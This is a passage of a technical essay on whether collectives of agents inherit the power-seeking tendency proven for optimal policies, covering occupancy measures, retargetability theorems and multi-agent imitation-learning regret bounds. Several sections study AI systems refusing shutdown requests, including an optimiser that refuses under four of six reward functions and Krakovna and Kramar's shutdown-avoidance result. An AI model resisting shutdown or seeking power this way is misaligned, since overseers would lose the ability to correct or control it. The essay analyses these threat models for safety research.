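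number of R with c(R) in D = number of R with d(R) in D ≥ number of R with d(R) in D′ = number of R with c(R) in D′.

The two equalities hold because the collective's occupancy measures match the optimiser's, and the theorem gives the inequality. So at least as many reward functions lead the collective to D as to D′.

Proposition 6.9 concerns first actions, and a similar argument works at any fixed discount rate below 1. The collective's return is a weighted average of its returns from each first action it might take. None of these can exceed the optimal return, so if their average equals it, every first action the collective takes with positive probability must be optimal. When only one first action is optimal, the collective takes it, and the collective's count over the orbit matches the optimiser's.

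The optimum is usually unique. There are finitely many options, and two options with different visit distributions tie only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation. Rewards drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero. But a tendency has to hold in every orbit, including those where several states share the same reward, and simple goals often produce such orbits.

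### When optimal options tie

Suppose the goal in the three-outcome example is only to avoid one end state, which has reward −1 while every other state has reward 0. An optimiser that maximises average reward then has two equally good end states to choose from. Suppose it chooses *a* whenever *a* is among the best.

| Penalised state | Optimal end states | Optimiser's choice |
|---|---|---|
| a | b1, b2 | Right |
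| b1 | a, b2 | Left |
| b2 | a, b1 | Left |

This optimiser goes left for two of the three reward functions. The full orbit also includes versions that penalise the start or one of the corridors. Those penalties don't affect average reward, so all three end states tie and the optimiser again goes left. It goes left in five of the six versions, although going right leads to more outcomes.

Theorem 6.13 still holds, because it concerns which outcomes are optimal, and an optimiser may choose any of them. Turner and colleagues count an outcome as optimal if at least one optimal policy leads to it, so in the table, ending on the right is optimal for all three reward functions and ending in *a* is optimal for two. A collective that matches this optimiser throughout the orbit also goes left in five cases out of six, so matching the optimiser does not give it a tendency to go right.

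The result therefore depends on the rule for breaking ties. If the optimiser instead tossed a fair coin to choose between its two best end states, it would go left for one of the three reward functions in the table on average, restoring the two-to-one ratio. The rule matters most for goals that penalise one end state and assign equal reward to the others. If end state a represented shutdown, an optimiser with the first rule would accept shutdown under every goal that didn't penalise it, and so would a collective that matched the optimiser.

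### One coin toss or many

Critics of the occupancy standard can object that it ignores the order of events. Suppose a cart starts each round at a depot, visits either a northern or a southern site, and returns. One collective tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to choose the site it will visit in every round. Another tosses the coin afresh each round. At every moment, both have the same probability of being at each place and taking each action, so their state and state-action measures are equal at every discount rate. At γ = 0.9, both spend 5.26 units of discounted time at the depot and 2.37 at each site. But after ten rounds the first collective has missed one of the sites, while the second has missed one with probability 1/512.

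Syed and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour a mixed policy and show how to convert any mixed policy into a memoryless one with the same return. They regard the memoryless version as simpler to describe. Laroche and colleagues point out that such a conversion can change the probabilities of whole trajectories, which may matter for algorithms that learn from whole trajectories.

For the power-seeking theorems, the difference does not affect which behaviour is optimal, because both collectives earn the same expected return under every reward function on states. The difference also cannot arise when the optimal visit distribution is unique. A collective with that distribution takes only optimal actions, and in any state it visits, all optimal actions must give the same probabilities for the next state. Otherwise, switching between them would produce a second optimal distribution. The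 collective therefore passes through each sequence of states with the same probability as the optimiser. In the depot example, both behaviours are optimal only if the two sites are equally good.

The objection has more force when a goal depends on a whole run, such as visiting both sites. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) studies such goals for groups of agents that try to spread their visits evenly. It distinguishes scoring the expected distribution of visits from averaging the scores of actual runs. When the score is entropy, both collectives get one bit for their expected split between the two sites. In a single run, the collective that tosses once gets zero because it visits only one site, while the other gets close to one bit if the run is long. For ordinary rewards, which add up over visits, both methods give the same answer.

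A modeller can handle many such goals by adding memory to the state, such as a record of which sites the cart has visited. The two collectives then have different visit distributions, so a match in occupancy measures is only as informative as the state description.

### Joint and member-level measures

Measuring each member separately can hide differences in how members coordinate. For example, two robots that each spend half their time in room 1 and half in room 2 might always move together, always stay apart, or move independently.

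| Behaviour | Both in room 1 | Both in room 2 | In different rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Apart | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If a vault opens only when both robots are in room 1, it could be open half the time, never or a quarter of the time, and each robot's occupancy measure would be the same in all three cases.

Zamboni and colleagues distinguish three distributions that can describe a group. The joint distribution covers combinations of all the members' states, a marginal distribution covers one member's states, and the mixture is the average of the marginals. They trained two agents in an environment with two rooms and a door that stays open only while an agent stands on a switch. The agents concentrated on a restricted area and had no incentive to coordinate when each tried to spread only its own visits across states. When they tried to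 spread the mixture instead, they divided the space and explored it more efficiently.

The states in the power-seeking theorems describe the whole environment, so a match has to use the joint distribution. Separate logs of each member's activity would not be enough to establish a match, however long they were, and collecting enough joint evidence can take many runs. Zamboni and colleagues bound the gap between scores based on a limited number of runs and scores based on the expected distribution. For the joint distribution, their bound grows with the square root of the ratio of joint states to runs. Ten members with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, so an observer would need a billion times as many runs to get the same guarantee for all ten jointly as for one member alone.

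### Near matches

Real systems will match an optimiser only approximately. For measures multiplied by 1 − γ, the difference in average return per step satisfies

difference in return ≤ (largest absolute reward) × Σₛ |f(s) − f′(s)|.

The sum is called the L1 distance between the two measures. Kim and colleagues use this inequality to bound how far a policy can be from optimal when its measure is close to that of a nearly optimal demonstrator. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a collective's measure is within 0.02 of an optimal one, the collective loses at most 0.02 reward per step.

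Two collectives can differ in important ways even when the distance between their occupancy measures is small. At γ = 0.99, a visit at time t has weight 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ, which is never more than 1%. If a collective spends one step in a state where it disables an alarm, but matches the optimiser at every other step, at most 1% of the measure moves from one state to another, so the L1 distance is at most 0.02. A permanent change can also have a small effect if it comes late. All the steps from time 459 onwards have a combined weight of less than 1%, so two collectives could behave identically until then, behave differently ever after, and remain within 0.02 of each other. The long-run measure would reflect a permanent change however late it came, but it gives no weight to a single visit.

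The inequality also depends on the size of the largest reward. If disabling the alarm has a reward of −1,000, giving it a weight of 1% lowers the average reward by 10 per step. A small L1 distance therefore guarantees a small loss only when no state is extremely good or bad compared with the others.

A collective whose long-run occupancy measures nearly match an optimiser's keeps most of the optimiser's tendency. In the three-outcome example, suppose the collective's measure is within 0.02 of the optimiser's for each of the six reward functions. Its probability of going right then differs from the optimiser's by at most 0.01 for each function. The optimiser goes right for four of the six, so the collective goes right for at least 3.96 of them on average.

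A near match in returns does not guarantee this. Suppose the three end states have rewards 10, 9.99 and 9.98 in some order, which gives six possible reward functions. A collective that always goes left, to end state a, never loses more than 0.02 per step compared with the optimiser. Yet the optimiser goes left for only two of the six reward functions.

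## The case that only outcomes under changing goals need to match

A collective can choose the larger set of outcomes under most goals even if its behaviour doesn't match that of any optimiser. On this view, the relevant property is how its outcomes change when its goals change. Turner and Tadepalli prove the theorem behind this claim in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They had single AI systems in mind, including trained systems that fall short of the best policy, but the proof does not depend on how many members a decision-maker has.

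### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision-maker by a function that takes a set of outcomes and a parameter θ, and returns the probability that the decision-maker ends up in that set. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else with parts that can be permuted. In one of their examples, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker picks the smaller set only when θ is 1. For a collective, θ could be a list of all the members' goals.

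Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. The decision-maker favours A at θ if it is more likely to end in A than in B. It is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter at which it favours A into one at which it favours B. It is multiply retargetable, with factor n, if each orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
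- The permuted parameters are all within the range of parameters under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit then favour B as favour A. The proof extends the swapping argument from one exchange to n permutations. If k parameters in an orbit favour A, each permutation sends them to k distinct parameters that favour B. The n groups of k don't overlap, because different permutations never produce the same parameter, so at least n × k parameters favour B.

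With n = 1, this is the tendency that Turner and colleagues prove for optimal policies, and a larger n makes it stronger. In the three-outcome example, an optimiser goes left in two of the six rows. Swapping a's reward with b1's, or with b2's, turns those two rows into four different rows in which the optimiser goes right, so n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen Theorem 6.13 in this way, which confirms a conjecture from the earlier paper. If D contains n copies of D′, the ratio is at least n to one.

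The count fails if different permutations produce the same parameters. Suppose a chooser goes left when the rewards of a, b1 and b2 are (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 5), and right for the other three orders. Starting from any order that leads left, swapping a's reward with b1's or b2's makes the chooser go right. But both swaps produce the same three orders, so three orders lead right and three lead left, rather than twice as many leading right. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate a chooser with the same structure to show why their proof needs an extra condition.

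### Outcome lotteries and expected utility

Checking every parameter of most decision-makers is impractical, so Turner and Tadepalli look for a broad class of them that is always retargetable. They start from outcome lotteries, which list a probability for each outcome. An outcome can be an end state, a whole trajectory or the possession of an object. The expected utility of a lottery is its inner product with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

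Turner and Tadepalli treat visit distributions as one kind of outcome lottery, with states as the outcomes. The occupancy standard is then a special case of a more general standard that also covers descriptions that leave out the route and the timing.

A decision is expected-utility-determined if the probability of choosing a lottery from a given set depends only on the expected utilities of the lotteries in that set and of all the lotteries on offer. The decision-maker can use those numbers in any way, even to choose poorly, but it can't treat two lotteries differently because of their labels.

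Theorem A.13 applies to every decision of this kind. A and B are subsets of C, the set of all available lotteries. The theorem requires B to contain n copies of A, each obtained by a pairwise exchange of outcomes that leaves the other copies in place. Each exchange must also leave C as a whole unchanged. If these conditions hold, at least n times as many utility functions in every orbit favour B as favour A.

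The condition on C is easy to overlook. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, with utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The options are a for certain, b for certain, and a gamble that gives b with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1. Let A contain only "a for certain" and B only "b for certain". Exchanging a and b turns A into B, so B contains a copy of A. But the exchange also turns the gamble into one between a and c, which isn't one of the options.

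| Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Value of the gamble | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | a |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | a |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 9 | b |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | b |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | a |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | Gamble |

Option a is best three times and b only twice, so there is no tendency towards B. The gamble competes mainly with b, and nothing competes with a in the same way.

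Whether C stays unchanged can depend on how much detail the lotteries include. If the outcomes in the cart example are the end states a, b1 and b2, swapping any two of them leaves the set of options unchanged. If the lotteries are discounted visit distributions, the swap must also exchange corridors L and R. That turns "right, then b2" into a route through L to b2, which doesn't exist, so Theorem A.13 no longer applies. For optimal choices, Turner and Tadepalli prove a version that lets them set aside such surplus options in B before checking that the rest stay unchanged. That version covers the cart, but with a factor of 1 instead of 2. For other decision rules, describing the problem by its end states is simpler and gives the stronger result.

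### Choosers that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli apply four decision rules to a simplified *Pac-Man* example with the same structure as the cart example. One direction leads to death and the other to one of two pieces of fruit. The optimiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility divided by a "temperature", which is 1 here. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

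The table gives each rule's probability of going right in the cart example. It includes three more rules from the same paper. One draws two options at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the better one. Another picks an end state at random, and the third always picks *a*. Each column of probabilities covers two of the six reward functions.

| Decision rule | a's reward is 10 | a's reward is 5 | a's reward is 0 | Favour right | Favour left |
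|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Better of two draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 4 | 2 |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Always a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All the rules except "always a" show the tendency. According to the paper's caption, two thirds of the reward functions strictly favour the larger set under each of its four rules. But the satisficer strictly favours that set for only two of the six reward functions and is evenly split for the other four. It still meets the definition because it never favours left.

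"Always a" fails because it chooses by label and ignores utility. The earlier optimiser, which chose a whenever a was among the best options, failed because of a milder dependence on labels. Expected utility didn't fully determine its choices, since it treated tied options differently. If it had broken ties at random, Theorem A.13 would have covered it.

These results mean that a collective does not need to match an optimiser's occupancy measure. The "better of two draws" rule could describe a committee of two in which each member proposes an end state at random and the committee adopts the better proposal. The committee reaches the best end state with probability 5/9, the second best with probability 3/9 and the worst with probability 1/9. Like any rule that gives all three end states some probability, this one could match only an optimiser that is indifferent among them. Yet it favours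 right for the same four reward functions as an ordinary optimiser does.

The members don't need to share a goal. Suppose three members each vote for their favourite end state, and the collective draws one ballot at random and follows it. If two members vote for a and one for b1, the collective goes left with probability 2/3. The orbit contains every set of votes obtained by permuting the end states in the same way on all the ballots.

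| Two votes for | One vote for | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| a | b1 | 1/3 |
| a | b2 | 1/3 |
| b1 | a | 2/3 |
| b2 | a | 2/3 |
| b1 | b2 | 1 |
| b2 | b1 | 1 |

The collective again favours right in four cases and left in two. Theorem 3.6 gives this ratio for any voting rule that treats the end states alike. If a has more than half the probability, swapping a and b1 on every ballot gives b1 more than half, and swapping a and b2 does the same for b2. Since b1 and b2 can't both have more than half, the two swaps produce different sets of ballots, so the factor is 2.

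Two collectives can also differ in timing. At γ = 0.9, a collective that waits at the start for ten steps before moving spends 6.86 units of discounted time there, while one that moves at once spends 1. Their occupancy measures are far apart, but if both then make the same choices, they reach the same end states under every goal.

The random chooser ignores its goal and still shows the tendency. It counts as retargetable only because it never favours the smaller set, so there is nothing to retarget. A collective whose members acted at random could therefore show a stronger tendency than an optimiser. The theorem predicts which set of outcomes a collective favours across goals, but it does not establish that the collective is pursuing anything, or how much POWER it has.

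### Reaching the best outcome more than half the time

A collective keeps an optimiser's tendency exactly if A and B together cover all the end states, and if every reward function in an orbit has a unique best end state that the collective reaches with a probability above one half.

The collective has a probability above one half of ending in whichever set, A or B, contains the best end state, so it favours that set. The collective and the optimiser therefore favour the same set under every reward function, and the two counts are identical.

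This tolerance allows much larger differences than the near matches considered earlier. If a collective reaches the best end state with probability p, the L1 distance between its long-run occupancy measure and the optimiser's is 2 × (1 − p). The tolerance allows any distance below 1, out of a maximum of 2.

One half is the exact limit for a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a collective always goes to *a* when *a* is best, and otherwise has an even chance of going to *a* or to the best end state. This collective favours left for two of the six reward functions and right for none. A collective below the limit can still show the tendency, as the random chooser does even though it reaches the best end state only one time in three.

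The guarantee concerns which side the collective favours, not how often it goes there. Suppose it always goes to a when a is best, and otherwise goes to the best end state with probability 0.51 and to a with probability 0.49. It then favours right for four of the six reward functions. But if someone picks one of the six at random and runs the collective once, it goes left with probability (2 + 4 × 0.49)/6, or 0.66. To guarantee that it goes right at least half the time on average, it would have to reach the best end state with probability at least 3/4. With one end state on the left and k on the right, this minimum is (k + 1)/(2k), which approaches one half as k grows.

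A learning problem in Turner and Tadepalli shows how a system could pass the one-half mark. A learner has five levers with fixed but unknown payoffs. On most trials it pulls the lever that looks best so far, but with probability ε it tries another one. Even when another lever looks best, the learner pulls the best one with probability ε/4, and a single pull is enough to recognise it. So after T trials, the learner has found the best lever with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ.

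With ε = 0.1, this bound passes one half after 28 trials and reaches 0.92 after 100. Turner and Tadepalli use 100 trials and conclude that the learner is retargetable from one lever to the other four with a factor of 4. Their argument holds only if ε is large enough, but they don't specify its value. With ε = 0.01, the bound after 100 trials is only 0.22, although the learner might do better than the bound.

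They also conjecture, more generally, that if a procedure's choices converge to those of a procedure with the tendency, then under mild conditions the first procedure will have the tendency too from some finite time onwards. Their example is value iteration, an algorithm that finds an optimal policy by repeatedly updating its estimate of each state's value.

For a single orbit with unique best end states, the one-half condition is enough to prove a result of this kind. The orbit contains finitely many reward functions, so if the probability of reaching the best end state approaches 1 for each, then after some time it stays above one half for all of them.

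A tendency has to hold in every orbit at once, which eventual optimal choice for each reward function doesn't guarantee. Suppose a procedure that has run for t steps goes right only if the best end state on the right beats a by more than 1/t. For any reward function that gives the three end states different rewards, the procedure eventually chooses as an optimiser would. But at any finite time, some orbits of these functions have rewards that all lie within 1/t of each other, and in those orbits the procedure goes left for all six functions. The mild conditions in the conjecture would have to exclude cases like this, for example by requiring rewards to differ by at least a fixed amount.

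### An algorithm that never leaves the room

A decision-maker can't be retargeted towards outcomes that it never learns to reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player crosses rooms full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Early learning algorithms struggled with the game because it rarely gives rewards.

If a perfect optimiser's reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, it tends to leave the first room, because far more screens require leaving than staying. The tendency is by a factor of at least the ratio of the first number of screens to the second, rounded down. A more realistic reward function gives a fixed positive reward for each type of item. A player who stays can finish with the key or with nothing, while a player who leaves can instead finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet,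 which gives a factor of 3.

By contrast, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in this game in published experiments. Turner and Tadepalli infer from this that it never picked up even the first key. If it never obtains an item, changing the rewards for items doesn't change anything it experiences in training. It therefore learns the same behaviour whatever those rewards are, and no permutation of them will get it out of the first room.

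An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would be retargetable. If it stayed for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores the game much more thoroughly, to be retargetable too. They ran no experiments of their own, and their comparison reflects the algorithms of the time. Based on this comparison, they speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so tend more strongly to seek power.

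For a collective, the relevant ability is what its members can do together. If two members must push together to move the cart right, each might respond perfectly to changes in their own rewards, and the pair might still never discover the right-hand corridor.

### Actions and final outcomes

The theorem applies to any set of things a decision-maker chooses between, so what the decision-maker tends to choose depends on what the rewards are attached to. In another example from Turner and Tadepalli, the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five first actions and will die unless it climbs down. If the rewards are attached to actions, a player that picks the most rewarding action chooses one of the other four under most permutations of those rewards, and dies. If the rewards are attached to later outcomes, most reward functions favour staying alive, so the player climbs down.

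This is a problem for inferring power-seeking from retargetability alone, because the same environment can produce opposite tendencies. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results may not be worrying for a system that is retargetable only over actions, but add that such a system seems "less practically useful". This is probably because its users would have to work out for themselves which actions achieve a task. Their answer is a prediction about which systems people will build, and no theorem supports it.

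Suppose each member of a collective follows instructions about its own moves, and a tester permutes those instructions. The test could show that the collective is highly retargetable over joint actions without showing whether it would reach a different end state if the desired one changed. To apply the result about end states, the tester has to permute the rewards of the end states and observe the collective's joint response.

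### Which changes of goal count

Every version of the result counts permuted goals, but a real collective has only the goals it was given. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes the results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad uses this limitation to object to the theorem about optimal policies, and expects many of his points to apply to later theorems that build on it.

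Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old woman cross the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. With the values swapped, this person would prefer robbery, but that doesn't mean they could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of permutations of the values that favour a crime, without making a crime much more likely. On this view, we can learn little about a system from counting permutations unless its training could easily have produced the permuted goals.

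Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to narrow the count to goals that training could produce. They consider all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Permuting the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training always gives another reward function in this set, which meets the requirement that permuted parameters stay within range.

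They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it can revisit some of the other states indefinitely. If shutdown is optimal under a goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit often enough makes carrying on optimal. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, which is 90% if n is 9.

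This result assumes that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random, and that the new situation leads to no state that the agent saw in training. Thorstad's objection applies to the first assumption, because he expects capable systems to learn from training which unfamiliar outcomes would be bad. If a collective matches an optimiser's outcomes across an orbit, it has the same tendency, and the same objection applies to it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds that such results are more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

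The count also depends on how finely a modeller divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations of the rewards favour entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and value them alike, but that would mean abandoning the permutation counting that produced the original result.

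The same problem arises in the cart example. If a modeller splits end state a into three that differ only in a trivial detail, the cart has three end states on the left and two on the right. When all five have different rewards, an optimiser goes left for three fifths of the permutations. A collective that matches the optimiser does the same, so its tendency has reversed from right to left without any change in the cart.

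## The case that actions must match, even in states never reached

An occupancy measure describes a system's behaviour only in the states it visits from one starting state. But some of the most important decisions may arise in states that normal operation never reaches, such as the moment after someone tries to shut the system down. Requiring actions to match in every state covers these decisions too.

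Turner and colleagues use their theorems to warn that systems that maximise average reward would generally stop their designers from deactivating them, if they physically could. A collective can match an optimiser's occupancy measure for every goal in an orbit without having this tendency. Suppose a collective runs a machine that can do job J1 forever, or switch to job J2 and do that forever. If an operator requests a shutdown, the machine enters state Q. The members can then comply, which turns the machine off permanently, or refuse, which returns it to J1. Without a request, the machine can reach neither Q nor the off state.

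Let J1, J2 and the off state have rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and let only average reward count. Starting from J1, the collective and the optimiser both settle on the job with the higher reward, so their occupancy measures match under all six reward functions. In Q, the optimiser complies only if the off state has the highest reward, so it refuses under four of the six. The collective could comply under all six or refuse under all six without changing its behaviour from J1.

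If the model included a small chance of a request at each step, Q would be on the path and an exact match would cover the response. The problem arises with events to which the model assigns zero probability, such as an operator's first intervention, a hardware fault or a member's departure from the plan.

Matching actions in every state closes this gap, as long as the optimiser in the comparison is optimal in every state. A policy that is optimal only from J1 can take any action in Q, because its return from J1 doesn't depend on what it does in Q.

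### Value gap and regret gap

In groups, a disturbance can come from a member. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a mediator that recommends an action to each member of a group, as a navigation app does for drivers. It learns from recordings of an expert mediator. Members may follow the recommendations blindly, or ignore them when they would gain by doing so.

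Let J(i, σ) be member i's expected return when everyone follows mediator σ. A deviation φ is a rule by which one member replaces some recommended actions with others, and J(i, σ, φ) is member i's return when it alone deviates in this way. For a learner σ and an expert E,

value gap = largest J(i, E) − J(i, σ) over all members i,

regret of σ = largest J(i, σ, φ) − J(i, σ) over all members i and deviations φ,

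regret gap = regret of σ − regret of E.

The value gap measures how much worse off a member could be under the learner if everyone obeys. Regret measures the strongest incentive any member has to disobey. When regret is zero, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, in which no member gains by deviating alone.

Tang and colleagues split a member's gain from deviating under the learner into three terms:

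- the difference between the learner's and the expert's value when the member deviates
- the gain from the same deviation under the expert
- the difference between the expert's and the learner's value when everyone obeys.

An exact occupancy match makes the third term zero, and the second term depends only on the expert. But the first term depends on recommendations in states that the deviation leads to, and the expert may never visit those states.

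With a single decision-maker, the two gaps are equal. Deviating then just means choosing another policy, so the best achievable return is the same for the learner and the expert and cancels out of the regret gap.

With several members, equal regret is the stronger requirement. Tang and colleagues prove that if the learner and the expert have equal regret under every reward function, their state-action occupancy measures match. The proof uses a reward function that gives −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 otherwise. Any member can avoid the penalty by changing its own part of the joint action, so regret equals the expected number of times the group incurs the penalty. Equal regret under every such reward function therefore means that the learner and the expert spend equal time on every state-action pair.

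### A game with an exact match and a large regret gap

The converse is false. Theorem 4.3 in the same paper describes a game in which the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, H.

Two members share one reward and choose among actions a1, a2 and a3. If both choose a1 at the start, they enter a path on which every reward is 0. If member 1 chooses a2 instead, both members enter state s1. From there, the joint action (a2, a1) leads to a second path with a reward of 1 in each of its H − 2 states. The expert and the learner differ only in what they recommend in s1.

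| Mediator | At the start | In s1 | Return if both obey | Best return if member 1 deviates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | (a1, a1) | (a3, a3) | 0 | 0 |
| Learner | (a1, a1) | (a1, a1) | 0 | H − 2 |

Under the learner, member 1 can play a2 at the start and again in s1, while member 2 plays a1 as told. Under the expert, member 2 plays a3 in s1, so member 1 can't reach the rewards alone. The expert's regret is therefore 0 and the learner's is H − 2, or 98 in a game of 100 steps. No amount of recorded play would reveal the difference, because the expert never visits s1.

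The deviation in this game would do no harm, since both members share the reward and would gain from it. The expert is also not a central optimiser, which would choose (a2, a1) twice and collect the H − 2 itself. This limits what the theorem implies for a collective that matches an optimiser. If the members share the optimiser's reward function and the collective earns the same maximum return, no member can gain by deviating, because the resulting joint policy can't earn more than the maximum. The regret gap is then zero whatever the collective would do off the path.

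For a collective of this kind, behaviour in states it never reaches matters only if something other than a self-interested member disturbs the system. If members have their own goals, this behaviour also affects whether the match lasts, because a member who gains by deviating can pull the whole collective away from the matched behaviour.

### Covering the states that deviations reach

Tang and colleagues also give conditions that limit the regret gap. Their bounds use three quantities:

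- ε is the imitation error, which is the average difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in the states that the expert visits.
- β, the coverage constant, is a minimum share of time that the expert spends in each state.
- u is a limit on how much a single step's mistake can cost the expert.

If β is above zero, the regret gap is at most on the order of εuH/β for two standard methods, behavioural cloning (which fits a policy directly to recorded actions) and inverse reinforcement learning.

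A modified version of the game shows why the bound needs the factor 1/β. Suppose the expert enters s1 in two of every 1,000 runs. In that state, it recommends (a2, a1) half the time and (a3, a3) otherwise. The learner does the same, except that it recommends (a1, a1) in place of (a3, a3). Averaged over 100 steps, the learner's error is 0.002 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.00001. If the rewarding path is worth 98, the regret gap is still 49, because a member who deviates at the start can ensure that the game reaches s1.

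Two algorithms from the same paper, MALICE and BLADES, remove 1/β from the bound, leaving it on the order of εuH. MALICE gives more weight to errors in states that deviations would make common, but still requires the expert to visit every state. BLADES drops that requirement by asking the expert what it would do in the states that deviations reach. Both algorithms define the imitation error over those states, so a small ε is harder to achieve.

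In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) later weakened the coverage condition for two-player games in which the players' rewards are exactly opposed. They measure success by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Their condition requires coverage only of the states that a best response would reach. If the expert never visits one of those states, recordings may not be enough. For any method that learns only from recordings, they construct such a game in which the Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of the transitions.

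The expert may avoid a state because of what would happen there. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. Player 2 chooses between a safe state, where nobody earns anything, and a contest that player 1 wins on average if it plays well. Against the expert, player 2 always chooses the safe state, but only because of how the expert would play in the contest. The recordings therefore contain no contests. A learner trained on them hasn't learned how to play the contest, and player 2 can exploit this by entering it.

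The paper uses this construction to prove that any method limited to recordings can have a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60. Asking the expert about unvisited states solves the problem but may take many queries. For the first method in the 2025 papers that needs no separate tool for computing best responses, the bound on the number of queries grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is now the target Nash gap. A later method reduces this to 1/ε², so halving the target multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 256.

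*Matching Multiple Experts* shows that recordings are enough if the expert visits every state, because an exact match of state-action measures then fixes the policy everywhere and the learner recovers the expert's equilibrium. When the match is approximate and each of the n players has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest imitation error of any player. For two players with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.4.

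Another approach is to infer behaviour in unvisited states from behaviour in similar visited ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes states and actions by numerical features. If an unvisited state has features like those of visited ones, the recordings can contain information about how to act there. But the features must also describe the rewards and transitions well, and giving every state the same features would rarely do that in a real game. A shutdown request may differ from everything in the recordings in ways that affect how the collective responds.

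The answer may also depend on how many members a learner replaces. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies very large populations and separately considers how far an imitated policy is from equilibrium if everyone uses it, and how far it is from a best response if one agent uses it among experts. A test that inserts one new member into an established collective addresses only the second case.

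### Where equal actions ask too much

A test that requires identical actions can reject a collective because of differences that have no effect. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a state if both give every next state the same probability. In the earlier cart example, ringing the bell is equivalent to leaving it alone, but two policies that differ only in ringing it would still fail the test.

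Collectives have many such differences because their members can swap roles. Suppose a gate opens when one member pulls a lever and another holds a latch, regardless of who does which. If an optimiser always chooses (pull, hold) and a collective always chooses (hold, pull), they never choose the same joint action, but the gate opens in the same way each time.

When the state records who did what, swapping two members' actions can lead to a different state. If the first member ends up inside the gate in one case and the second member does in the other, the two joint actions lead to different states and are not equivalent. Treating these outcomes as the same requires relabelling states as well as actions.

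Replacing an action with an equivalent one changes neither the visit distributions nor POWER, so a standard that ignores such replacements is enough for applying the power-seeking theorems. Someone who cares about the actions themselves would need the stricter standard.

### Where nearly equal actions give too little

Exact action matching implies an occupancy match, but approximate action matching can leave the occupancy measures far apart. Suppose an optimiser stays on a path forever, and a collective chooses the same action with probability 0.99 in every state on that path. Any other action takes the collective off the path for good. After 100 steps, it is still on the path with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

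If each step on the path earns 1 and every other step earns 0, the expected loss is 0.53 over 10 steps and 37.2 over 100. Multiplying the number of steps by ten multiplies the loss by about 70, because an early mistake also costs all the later rewards. The chance of having made a mistake by step t is at most tε, where ε is the chance per step, so the expected loss over H steps is at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

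This grows roughly with the square of H. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, establish a quadratic bound for imitation learning in general. They trace the problem to training on the expert's states, when the learner's own actions determine which states it will face. Their remedy is to train over several episodes while gradually replacing the expert's policy with the learned one, and they report better performance in a racing game and a version of *Mario Bros.*

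Tang and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to groups, showing that behavioural cloning leaves a value gap of at most order εH². The gap grows only in proportion to H if the system can recover from mistakes with limited loss of reward and the error is small in the states the learner itself visits. In the path example, a collective that returned to the path after one bad step would lose about 1 reward per 100 steps.

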